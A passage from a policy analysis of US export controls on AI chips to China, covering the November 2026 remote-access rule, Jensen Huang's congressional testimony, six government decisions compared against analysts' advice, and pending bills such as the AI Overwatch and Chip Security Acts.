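The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes its main parts:

- **Data centers that serve Chinese companies.** An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit applies anywhere in the world and counts linked data centers together.
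- **Exports to five more countries.** Advanced chips now need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the US.
- **Existing services.** Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, which it did not do for the April 2025 letters or before the January rule.

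The limit of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H200s, or 200 to 220 B300s. That many H200s could train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in about four and a half months, assuming the same efficiency as in the earlier estimate for that model. An operator could also serve Chinese customers from several data centers, each below the limit, as long as they were not linked. Splitting the chips up would hamper pre-training much more than inference.

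BIS went back to measuring only computing speed for this limit, even though much of the work companies rent chips for is inference. At the limit, a data center with H200s would have about twice the combined memory bandwidth of one with B300s. The H20 appears to be exempt. Morrison Foerster writes that the data center control covers chips in two entries on the control list, and the H20 is in a different, lower entry.

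It is unclear how much of Nvidia's business the rule affects. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of its total revenue. For the October quarter, that would be about $11 billion, of which licensed chips made up $2.4 billion. The rest could include gaming chips and network equipment, but also chips that Chinese companies bought for data centers abroad.

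### Testimony in Congress

House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later, he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the hearing by calling smuggling and remote access by Chinese developers unacceptable. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

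Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but maintained that the company had followed the export rules. In his written statement, which is more carefully worded, he says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China", and that he himself did not believe Megaspeed was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

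Huang's statement does not fully answer the legal question, because a company can have "knowledge" under US export rules without being certain that a customer is a smuggler. The answer depends on which warning signs Nvidia saw and how it responded, which the statement does not cover.

The statement also lists changes in how Nvidia handles export compliance. The company has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang, who had returned as chief executive by the time of the hearing. Nvidia has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, though Huang said no company could stop smuggling alone.

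A White House official said on December 2 that Lutnick would testify, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*. He had not testified by December 5. Mollman and Feldman write that the committee authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

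## When is sound technical analysis of a chip overridden?

Between 2023 and 2026 the US government made six main decisions about AI chips for China, and two of them went against the policy that most outside analysts favored based on their findings. These were the decisions to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025 and to approve the H200 that December. Both times President Trump made the decision himself during a truce with China, and no group of senior officials is known to have argued the analysts' case to him. Trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying contributed to both decisions, but neither was enough by itself, since Trump also restricted chips during trade talks and against Nvidia's wishes.

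### Four meanings of "overridden"

People say that a decision overrode the analysis in at least four different situations:

- The analysis is refuted. Someone shows that the findings are wrong. A government that drops the advice for this reason is simply learning something.
- The analysis is outweighed. The decision-maker accepts the findings but cares more about something else, such as calm relations with China or a company's sales.
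- The analysis is not consulted. The decision-maker never hears the findings, or hears only from people who dispute them.
- The analysis is beside the point. The findings are right, and the decision-maker may know them, but the decision turns on another question. Measurements of memory bandwidth won't move an official who only asks whether a chip belongs to Nvidia's newest generation.

A refuted analysis hasn't really been overridden. In the other three situations the findings still stand, but outsiders can't easily tell these situations apart because officials rarely disclose what they read.

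The July 2025 decision shows how hard it is to tell why technical analysis did not prevail. Two senior House Democrats inferred from reports of Trump's meeting with Jensen Huang that the president had not consulted the departments that review export controls. Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council spoke of careful scrutiny, which would mean that the analysis was outweighed. Howard Lutnick's remarks about magnets are consistent with the analysis being either outweighed or irrelevant to the decision. Only the explanation that someone refuted the analysis has little support.

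In the H200 decision, officials came closer to refuting the technical analysis. They reportedly expected that Huawei could make a few million of its 910C chips in 2026. Three million 910Cs would have about three-quarters of the computing speed of three million H200s, so if the forecast was right, American sales would have added much less to China's supply than critics feared. McGuire assumed, as a high estimate, that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, only half of them 910Cs. On that assumption, three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The administration never published its forecast, so outsiders can't check whether it had better information or had picked a convenient number.

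### Which claims about the H20 were technical?

Three of the disputed claims about the H20 were technical, meaning that measuring or counting could settle them. They concerned the chip's speed, the quality of Chinese substitutes and how many substitutes Huawei could make. Published tests largely settle the question of speed. The number of Huawei chips is much less certain, with estimates for 2025 ranging from 200,000 to 400,000, but it is still a factual question.

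Other claims were forecasts about how companies and governments would behave, such as whether H20 sales would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software or whether a shortage would make Huawei improve faster. These questions have answers too, but someone who understands memory bandwidth has no special authority on them. There is now some evidence on whether chip sales keep China dependent on Nvidia. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, concluded that the H200 policy did not appear to be changing China's push to build its own chips and software. It cites reports that Beijing was approving some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware.

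The remaining claims were value judgments about how much additional Chinese AI capability the US should accept in return for rare earths, revenue or a quieter relationship, which no benchmark can settle. The April 2025 paper by IFP (the Institute for Progress) contains a good deal of technical work, but it also calls Chinese development of frontier AI on cutting-edge chips "an avoidable national security risk". Although many people in both parties agree, this is a judgment about which risks matter, and the H20's specifications neither support nor undermine it.

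Roger Pielke, a political scientist who studies how governments use science, makes a similar distinction in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He imagines a group of people who may be in the path of a tornado and all want to survive, so good information about the storm is nearly enough to settle what they should do. He contrasts this with the abortion debate, in which people disagree about values and more data will not resolve the disagreement. The H20 debate had elements of both. Members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party mostly shared the aim of holding back Chinese AI, so the facts about the chip mattered a lot to them. Officials who put more value on the truce with Beijing could accept the same facts and reach another conclusion.

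The government had also never settled what the controls were for. Tang and Tran distinguish three possible aims: capping Chinese capability, slowing its progress, or shaping the conditions under which China develops. Evidence that the H20 is useful in China is a reason to block it if the aim is to cap or slow China, but a reason to sell it if the aim is to keep Chinese developers on American technology, because they won't come to depend on a chip they don't need. An official could therefore have accepted every benchmark in the critics' papers and still favored H20 sales.

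Trump's description of the H20 as "obsolete" is an odd defense of selling it. If the chip had been worthless to Chinese companies, selling it would have done little harm, but it would also have done little to fulfill Lutnick's hope of getting their developers "addicted".

Pielke also distinguishes between an issue advocate, who argues for one course of action, and an honest broker, who sets out several with their likely consequences. He accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who present their preferred policy as if the science required it. IFP advocated openly, with numbered recommendations. But the bare statement that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 sounded as if it settled the matter, although it held only for small batches of requests. Huang, the advocate on the other side, had a direct financial interest. In July 2025 there seems to have been no honest broker whose job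 was to show the president what each option would do. The agencies that debated the 2023 limits came closer to filling that role, since the Commerce Department proposed a more permissive option and others had months to argue against it.

### Six decisions compared

The last column of the table compares each result with the policy that most outside analysts favored. A match does not prove that the analysis caused the decision.

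| Decision | What analysts said | Who decided | Trade talks with China | What industry stood to lose | Bound by statute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule | Chips with slower links were still good for training | BIS, after months of debate among agencies | No known bargaining over chips | A800 and H800 sales | No | Tighter limits, in line with the analysis |
| April 2025, H20 | Its memory made it strong at inference | The administration, on "the President's directive" | None yet, during a tariff fight | A $4.5 billion charge and about $10.5 billion in sales | No | License required, in line |
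| July to August 2025, H20 | Huawei could not make enough substitutes | Trump, after meeting Huang | Yes, a truce | Up to $8 billion in sales a quarter | No, and no court tested the ban on license fees | Sales allowed, against |
| Late 2025, B30A | It had 11 to 13 times the H20's computing speed | Trump, with nearly all senior advisers opposed to sales | Yes, around a meeting with Xi | Future sales of a new chip | No | Sales refused, in line |
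| December 2025, H200 | It would add more than China could soon make | Trump, with BIS writing the conditions | Yes, a truce | Chinese sales of a chip already on the market | No | Sales allowed with conditions, against |
| November 2026 rule | Renting chips abroad got around the controls | Trump, with the Treasury and National Security Council drafting | Yes, days before a meeting with Xi | Sales to foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | No, but bills were pending | Tighter limits, in line |

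The results are less clear-cut than the last column suggests. The 2023 rule followed the analysis of training but left memory bandwidth uncontrolled. The H200 approval went against the analysts, but its conditions addressed some of the critics' points about the H20.

The November 2026 rule resembles technical advice even more closely. In a February memo, Tang and Tran had reported that members of their institute's working group thought tighter limits on overseas data centers "quite doable", because the government can attach conditions to the export of the chips. The rule similarly requires a license according to how much computing power a data center provides to Chinese companies. The resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters read the memo, since members of Congress had also been discussing remote access.

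### Testing the explanations

The next table shows how often each proposed cause was present in the two decisions that went against the analysis and in the four that followed it.

| Proposed cause | Present in the two decisions against the analysis | Present in the four decisions in line with it |
|---|---|---|
| The president decided | 2 | 3 |
| Trade talks or a truce | 2 | 2 |
| Nvidia had direct access to the president | 2 | 3 |
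| No statute dictated the result | 2 | 4 |
| Officials publicly or privately disputed the facts | 2 | 0 |
| Senior officials are known to have united against the industry's position | 0 | 3 |

Moving decisions from BIS to the president does not by itself explain the pattern, because Trump sided with the analysts three times, but it did make the results less stable. Caputo and Curi report that in 2026 Lutnick had met Trump privately to change his mind about the limits. When Lutnick said on November 5 that he needed to check with the president, someone in the room proposed going that day. The group went to the Oval Office at about 5 p.m., where Trump telephoned Elon Musk and then agreed to the controls. Nobody in this account mentions a technical assessment. The analysts' side won, but it could plausibly have lost if the meeting had taken place a day later with different people in the room.

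The timing of US decisions suggests that the government tightens chip controls before trade talks, when it wants leverage, and relaxes them afterward to keep the peace. The US imposed the H20 control a month before the Geneva talks and lifted it a month after the London talks. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Trump approved the H200 about six weeks after he met Xi Jinping. The November 2026 rule came three days before Trump was due to meet Xi again. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) observes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings.

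The B30A doesn't fit the cycle, because the White House refused to allow its sale just after a summit. There is also good evidence that officials began planning the April 2025 control before the tariff fight. The cycle may explain the timing of some decisions, but an analyst can't use it to predict which chips the government will restrict.

Nvidia's influence is harder to judge. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry often gets the regulation it wants because each firm has a lot at stake, while the cost to everyone else is spread across many people. AI chip controls fit this description unusually well, since one company stood to lose billions of dollars, while the possible harm to national security was diffuse and lay in the future.

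But Nvidia did not always win. Its biggest loss came in April 2025, when the government restricted the H20 anyway. Huang also failed to get approval for the B30A. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call regulation captured only if it moves repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and only if the industry deliberately caused this. Huang lobbied for the H20 and H200 sales, but the two sides dispute whether those sales were against the public interest. Nvidia also won only two of five decisions under Trump, which is not a very consistent record.

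The case also differs from the usual picture of capture, in which an agency grows too close to the companies it regulates, because in July 2025 Nvidia appealed to officials above the agency. James Kwak's idea of "cultural capture", from the same book, fits somewhat better. He argues that regulators can come to share an industry's worldview through social contact and respect for successful people, without any bribe or promise of a job. Caputo and Curi write that Huang had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips to China was good for national security. That could be cultural capture or ordinary persuasion by someone with a decent argument.

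One way to tell whether officials accept an argument because of the evidence is to see how they respond when its prediction fails. Huang's argument implied that Chinese companies would buy the H20 and stay with Nvidia. Beijing blocked the chip within weeks, and the administration then offered a much better one, the H200. Officials seem to have been more attached to the conclusion than to the evidence, although they may have thought the H20 was too weak to tempt Beijing. David Sacks, at least, expressed doubts when China seemed to turn down the H200 too.

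Trump stayed loyal to Huang through the scandal of November 2026. Huang resigned on November 12 after admitting to an affair with an executive whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on November 23, after Trump assured it that Huang posed no national security risk, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). The new rule came out between those dates, when Nvidia was in a poor position to resist. Trump had already approved action three times while Huang was still chief executive, so the resignation can't explain the decision itself, though it may explain why the Commerce Department finally stopped delaying.

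The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide which chips need a license, and it exempts most of those decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review. This discretion explains how the government could restrict the H20 in April 2025 and promise licenses in July without changing any published rule. But the executive branch had it in every case, so it can't explain why some decisions went one way and some the other.

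*U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that even the November 2026 rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. According to Reuters, the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers less of a threat. Online retail and social media are the main businesses of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but all three also develop AI models, so the rule's effect on them depends heavily on which of their systems the department counts as exempt.

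Congress came close to removing some of this discretion in late 2026. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. One of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

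In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. BIS then included a form of that priority in its January 2026 conditions for the H200. Exporters ended up with a similar obligation, but one that BIS can change on its own, which it could not have done with a law.

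### Did room for dispute matter?

The best explanation in the table seems to be that analysis is overridden when it leaves room for dispute, since officials disputed the facts in both decisions that went against the analysis and in none of the others. Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that Huawei had an equivalent chip, and officials later used a high forecast of Huawei's production to justify the H200 decision.

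Officials may, however, have looked for weak points in the analysis only after they had a reason to set it aside. The analysis was just as open to dispute in April 2025, when the claim that the H20 was faster than the H100 was already misleading, but no official wanted to argue about it because the government had decided to impose controls.

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that on contested subjects there is usually enough legitimate science for each side to find facts that support its position. The H20 is a good example. Huawei's 2025 production could replace roughly all the H20s on order if measured by computing speed, but at most a quarter of them if measured by memory bandwidth. More precise benchmarks would not have settled which measure to use, because that depends on which uses of AI the government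 most wants to limit.

Support for controls within the government seems to have mattered more. In 2023 the White House and three agencies rejected Commerce's plan to allow a chip like the A800. Nearly all of Trump's senior advisers opposed B30A sales, and in November 2026 four of them argued for controls in the Oval Office. In July 2025, by contrast, Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks all defended the H20 sales, and the National Security Council's technology directorate had closed. AsiaOne attributes the H200 approval to the Xi summit and months of lobbying by Huang, and mentions no similar opposition.

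This explanation has a weakness too, because advisers sometimes support what they think the president already wants. It also does not explain why they opposed one chip and accepted another. Bessent pushed for the November 2026 rule but said a few days later that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, as ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports.

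His distinction between older and newer chips, which depends on a chip's place in Nvidia's product line, may best explain the decisions since July 2025. Trump allowed the H20 and H200, which belong to Nvidia's previous generation, but refused the B30A, a Blackwell chip. In Shenzhen in November 2026, he said he would approve Blackwell sales in two or three years "because they'll have something else", according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

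Outside analysts had mostly been answering a different question, which was how much a chip would add to what China could get elsewhere. The two questions can have opposite answers. The H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A would have had, so for decode at small batch sizes the government approved the better chip and refused the worse one. If this reading is right, much of the technical work on the H20, however good, was irrelevant after July 2025. This reading does not explain why the government restricted the H20 in April, when it was already an older chip.

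### What six cases can show

Six decisions are enough to disprove the rules that Nvidia always gets its way, that trade talks always loosen controls, and that a president who decides personally always ignores the analysts. Each rule has at least two counterexamples among the six.

Six decisions are not enough to rank the causes. There are as many proposed causes as decisions, and several of the causes tend to occur together. The decisions also depend on each other, so statistically they are closer to one long case than to six separate ones. The same president made five of them, the same company was at the center of all six, and each decision changed the conditions for the next. For example, Beijing's rejection of the H20 was part of the reason Nvidia needed approval for a better chip.

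The result of the comparison also depends on the dates chosen. In May and August 2026, Trump approved action on diverted chips and the Commerce Department did nothing. If the comparison had ended that September, the last row would show analysis that the government had failed to act on. A similar delay followed the October 2023 rules. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* noted that the press expected further updates at least once a year, yet the H20 stayed on the market for about 18 months. A list of decisions leaves out such delays, although a company may gain as much from postponing a control for a year as from defeating it.

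### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

An older dispute helps separate some of the causes because it involved different presidents, companies and technology. In the 1990s the US controlled exports of high-performance computers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like total processing performance (TPP), this measure combined the number of operations with the length of the numbers a machine worked on. Computer makers complained that ordinary business machines would soon exceed the limits and lobbied for higher ones.

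The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a way to find a sensible limit in three steps:

1. Find the fastest computers that the government can no longer control, because they are small, cheap, widely sold or easy to upgrade. A limit below this level will not work.
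2. Find the lowest speed that important military and intelligence applications need. A limit above this level protects nothing that matters.
3. If the second figure is higher than the first, choose a limit between them. If it is not, the control has lost its justification.

Under this method, engineers can estimate both boundaries, and elected leaders can choose a point between them according to how much risk they accept. Goodman and colleagues estimated that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995 and that this level would rise to about 7,000 within two years. In October 1995 President Clinton announced new limits of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia.

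The decision matched the study but also gave the industry much of what it wanted, so it is hard to tell from the match alone whether the study or the industry persuaded the White House. The Government Accountability Office (1998), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the study lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion that such machines could not be controlled, and that it had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes.

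In 1997, news broke that the American company Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a license. Congress responded in that year's defense bill by requiring companies to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the same group of countries. Agencies had ten days to object. A president who wanted to raise that level had to send Congress a justification and wait 180 days.

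The law slowed the process, but computers kept getting faster. In 1999 Apple boasted in advertisements that the government classed its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer. By January 2002 President George W. Bush had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1995. A statute can stop a president from abruptly reversing a control, but it can also keep a limit in place after the reasons for it have gone. The AI Overwatch Act would reduce this problem by making its Blackwell ban temporary. If it became law at the end of 2026, the ban's 18-month minimum would end in mid-2028, a few months before the earliest date Trump gave for approving the sales.

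The Stanford method exposes gaps in both sides' arguments about the H20. Officials who said that Huawei had an equivalent chip were addressing the first step, arguing that the US could no longer keep this level of performance from China. They left out quantity, and Huawei could not make enough chips to support that argument. The critics handled the first step well but did not complete the second. They showed that a million H20s would be very useful for running AI models, but not which military or intelligence capabilities would be possible only with that many chips. The Government Accountability Office had found much the same gap in the Stanford study.

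### Are elected leaders entitled to decide otherwise?

Defenders of the July 2025 decision can reply that voters elect a president, not analysts, to weigh security against prosperity and peace. An expert on chips has no better claim than anyone else to say how much of one should be given up for another. If China could stop American car factories by withholding magnets, a president might reasonably accept some additional Chinese AI capability to keep the factories running.

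The law partly supports this. The Export Control Reform Act tells the government to use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". Pielke's argument also supports it, since he thinks that experts who try to settle a conflict of values with facts damage both science and democracy. If analysts tell the president the downsides of a choice and he accepts them for good reasons, the analysis has served its purpose.

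The reply is convincing, but it covers only one of the ways in which governments override analysis, which is to weigh the findings against other aims. A president can't do that if he hasn't heard the findings, and no mandate entitles him to decide that Huawei makes more chips than it does. The law also limits his right to trade one aim for another, and the ban on license fees suggests that Congress did not want licenses to be for sale.

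Voters and Congress also need to know that a trade is taking place. Kessler, the head of BIS, denied under oath in June 2025 that chip controls were trade leverage, but weeks later Bessent called the H20 control a negotiating chip. Members of Congress who believed Kessler's denial had no reason to ask what the US was getting in return, or whether it was enough.

Trump was more open about the conflict in November 2026. On the day the rule came out, he told reporters that one side did not want to insult China and the other wanted to "do what you have to do" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). "You can't say either is wrong or right," he added. That fairly describes a choice between values, and it is much easier to argue with than the claim that a chip is obsolete. But part of the dispute that month was over whether companies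 were diverting Nvidia chips to China, which is a factual question that one side could get wrong.

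## How can hardware analysts and policy practitioners make their advice last?

Advice on chips seems to last longer when it is written into a text that is hard to undo, and when its numbers still hold after people quote them without the footnotes. The Institute for Progress (IFP) made five recommendations in its April 2025 paper on the H20. BIS acted on the first before the paper appeared but later reversed itself, and by December 2026 the other four were at best partly in place. Controlling chips by memory bandwidth was the idea that got furthest, moving from the April 2025 letters into a bill that Congress was close to passing.

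### What became of the five recommendations?

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| BIS should stop the H20 shipments | BIS required a license in April 2025 and began granting licenses that August |
| Nvidia should investigate whether its Chinese customers were building supercomputers | No known inquiry of this kind, but stricter checks against smuggling from November 2026 |
| BIS should control inference chips by their HBM or memory bandwidth | Bandwidth limits in company letters and in the policy for reviewing licenses, but not in the published tests of which chips need one |
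| The White House should set up a technical team | No sign of one, though a bill would let the Commerce Department hire 25 experts |
| BIS should track chips after export | No legal requirement yet, but a tracking bill was close to passing |

IFP added a note soon after publication saying that its first recommendation was "no longer necessary". Three months later, the government promised Nvidia licenses.

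The second recommendation relied on BIS guidance, which requires an exporter that notices red flags to ask questions. If the answers explain the red flags, the exporter can go ahead. Otherwise, it must drop the sale or consult BIS. Nvidia's eventual measures were aimed at smugglers rather than supercomputers. On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, the company announced stronger compliance programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). It now requires some cloud companies outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, which tracks more than 100,000 chips, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience.

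Huang told senators that "knowing your end users is a real problem for the world", Mollman and Feldman report. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, and he believed the diversion happened further down the supply chain. His point is fair for smuggling, but it would have been a poor excuse in April 2025, when the press had already named the three companies ordering the H20s.

IFP wanted the technical team to sit in the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency, to forecast which chips mattered and advise on limits. Instead, the White House closed its technology directorate and BIS lost staff. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said the loss of technical experts had "significantly undermined" BIS, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*. She and a Republican colleague proposed the bill for 25 experts. More experts at BIS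 would help with the licenses, but they might not have been consulted on the July 2025 decision, which Trump made above the agency's level.

To track chips, IFP favored delay-based location verification, in which a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could also cause it. IFP proposed easier export terms for chips with this feature, since chipmakers otherwise had little reason to add it.

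### What made some of the advice usable?

IFP converted the H20's speed into a number of chips per data center, which a licensing officer could use. Few officials could act on "74 teraflops", but they could ask a buyer how it planned to divide 1.3 million chips among about 500 data centers, each with fewer than 2,700 chips.

The paper also identified an existing BIS power, the supercomputer end-use rule, and explained how BIS could use it immediately by sending Nvidia a letter. It offered a weaker alternative, a "red flag" letter, which would have required Nvidia to investigate without stopping the sale. The advice was realistic, since BIS had already sent the stronger kind of letter on its own.

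For the longer term, IFP gave BIS two drafts to choose from. IFP pointed out that controlling chips by their packaged HBM would reuse existing definitions, while a limit on memory bandwidth would be easier to update.

The numerical threshold was easy to update, which was useful but also let BIS set it to fit a chip the president had already approved, as it probably did in January 2026. The packaging option had no threshold to raise, although BIS could still have written an exception.

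### What made some of it fragile?

IFP left out the batch size when it wrote that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100, and anyone with Ant Group's published test results could have challenged the claim.

IFP also could have argued against the sales without the claim, using only two facts, that the H20 was useful for inference and that China couldn't get enough substitutes. Both would have been true even if the H20 had been slower than the H100 at every batch size. Comparing the H20 with a banned chip made a striking headline, but it tied IFP's argument to the figure that was easiest to attack.

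The April letters had a different weakness because BIS could relax them without a public process. IFP had anticipated this. It described the letter as a fix for the immediate threat and asked for a new rule to follow. A rule would have been somewhat harder to reverse because BIS would have had to publish and explain the change. But BIS could still have relaxed it, as it did with its published review policy for the H200.

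### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump approved the H200. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The bill would give Congress 30 days to review each proposed sale to an adversary, much as it reviews arms sales. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present.

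*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), a version offered for the House defense bill in June 2026, sets exact limits. It keeps the familiar tests of computing speed and density and adds the three bandwidth limits that BIS reportedly gave Intel in April 2025, including 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory. The bandwidth limits may have reached the bill through the administration, since Roll Call reports that the committee's version drew partly on its "technical assistance." The H20 stays under all the computing limits, as Nvidia designed it to, and the bill covers it only because of its memory bandwidth.

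The bill also has a higher tier of "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every license for China. The table applies the June text to several chips, using the H100's die area for the H200.

| Chip | License and review by Congress? | Automatic refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Yes, for its bandwidth alone | No |
| H200 | Yes | No. Its TPP is 15,824 and its density 19, and the limits are 21,000 and 21 |
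| B30A | Yes | Yes, with a TPP of at least 27,000 |
| A chip launched after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A chip launched after that date with the H20's computing speed and density and twice its bandwidth | Yes | No |

The last row is surprising because the bill took the H20 as its starting point. The upper tier doesn't count memory, so Nvidia could design a better inference chip for China and still apply for a license.

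Before approving a sale, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the quantity, buyer and conditions. It would also have to certify that the sale would not help China's military or reduce the supply of chips and HBM for American users, and attach the analysis behind each certification. A separate strategy report would have to estimate China's chip production and determine whether Chinese companies would stop developing their own chips if they could buy American ones. Officials made claims about both questions in 2025 without publishing any analysis.

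Congress would find it hard to block a sale the president wanted. It would have to enact a joint resolution within the review period, and because he could veto the resolution, it would normally need two-thirds of both chambers. Forty-two committee members voted for the review procedure, but it isn't clear how many of them would vote against a particular sale.

The delay and the paperwork might matter more. Under the June text, the review takes 60 days instead of 30 if BIS submits a sale between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is often away. If that had been the law when Nvidia announced its H20 applications on July 14, 2025, BIS could have issued the first licenses on September 12 at the earliest, instead of August 8. Officials would also have had to include the claim that Huawei had an equivalent chip in a technical assessment, and the Director of National Intelligence could have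 added a different assessment.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with what happens to chips after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026. Its sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, said it supported the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). This connection probably made it easier for Republicans to support than the Overwatch Act, which White House adviser David Sacks publicly opposed.

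The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the bill's March text for specifying only "periodic" audits. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence or borrow chips to fill the racks. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

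The March text also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, so much depends on what counts as feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that month. But Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Now that Nvidia tracks so many chips with its own software, the industry will find it harder to argue that tracking can't be done. Software that a customer installs may still be easier to evade than a check built into the chip.

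### Who opposed the bills, and where do they stand?

Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. In November, the columnist Todd Tiahrt called in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a defense bill without measures that would harm the chip industry. Chow reports that China's embassy also objected.

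By December, Huang seems to have dropped his opposition. According to Faisal, Republican Jim Banks told him at the Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against "my bill" and asked why he now supported it. Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks probably overstated how much went toward fighting his bill.

WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that in July Banks secured a place for the Overwatch Act in the Senate's defense bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Faisal writes that leaders of both chambers had agreed by December 4 to include both chip bills and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.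 As of December 5, negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chip bill was law.

The reported compromise bars Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Representative Gregory Meeks had expected the committee's version to bar them for at least two years, so the negotiators may have agreed to a shorter ban.

Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters in November that Congress was more likely to act because of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Nobody seems to have credited a new finding about chips. The analysis shaped what the bills contain, but the scandal did more to bring them close to a vote.

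### Would the law tie the president's hands?

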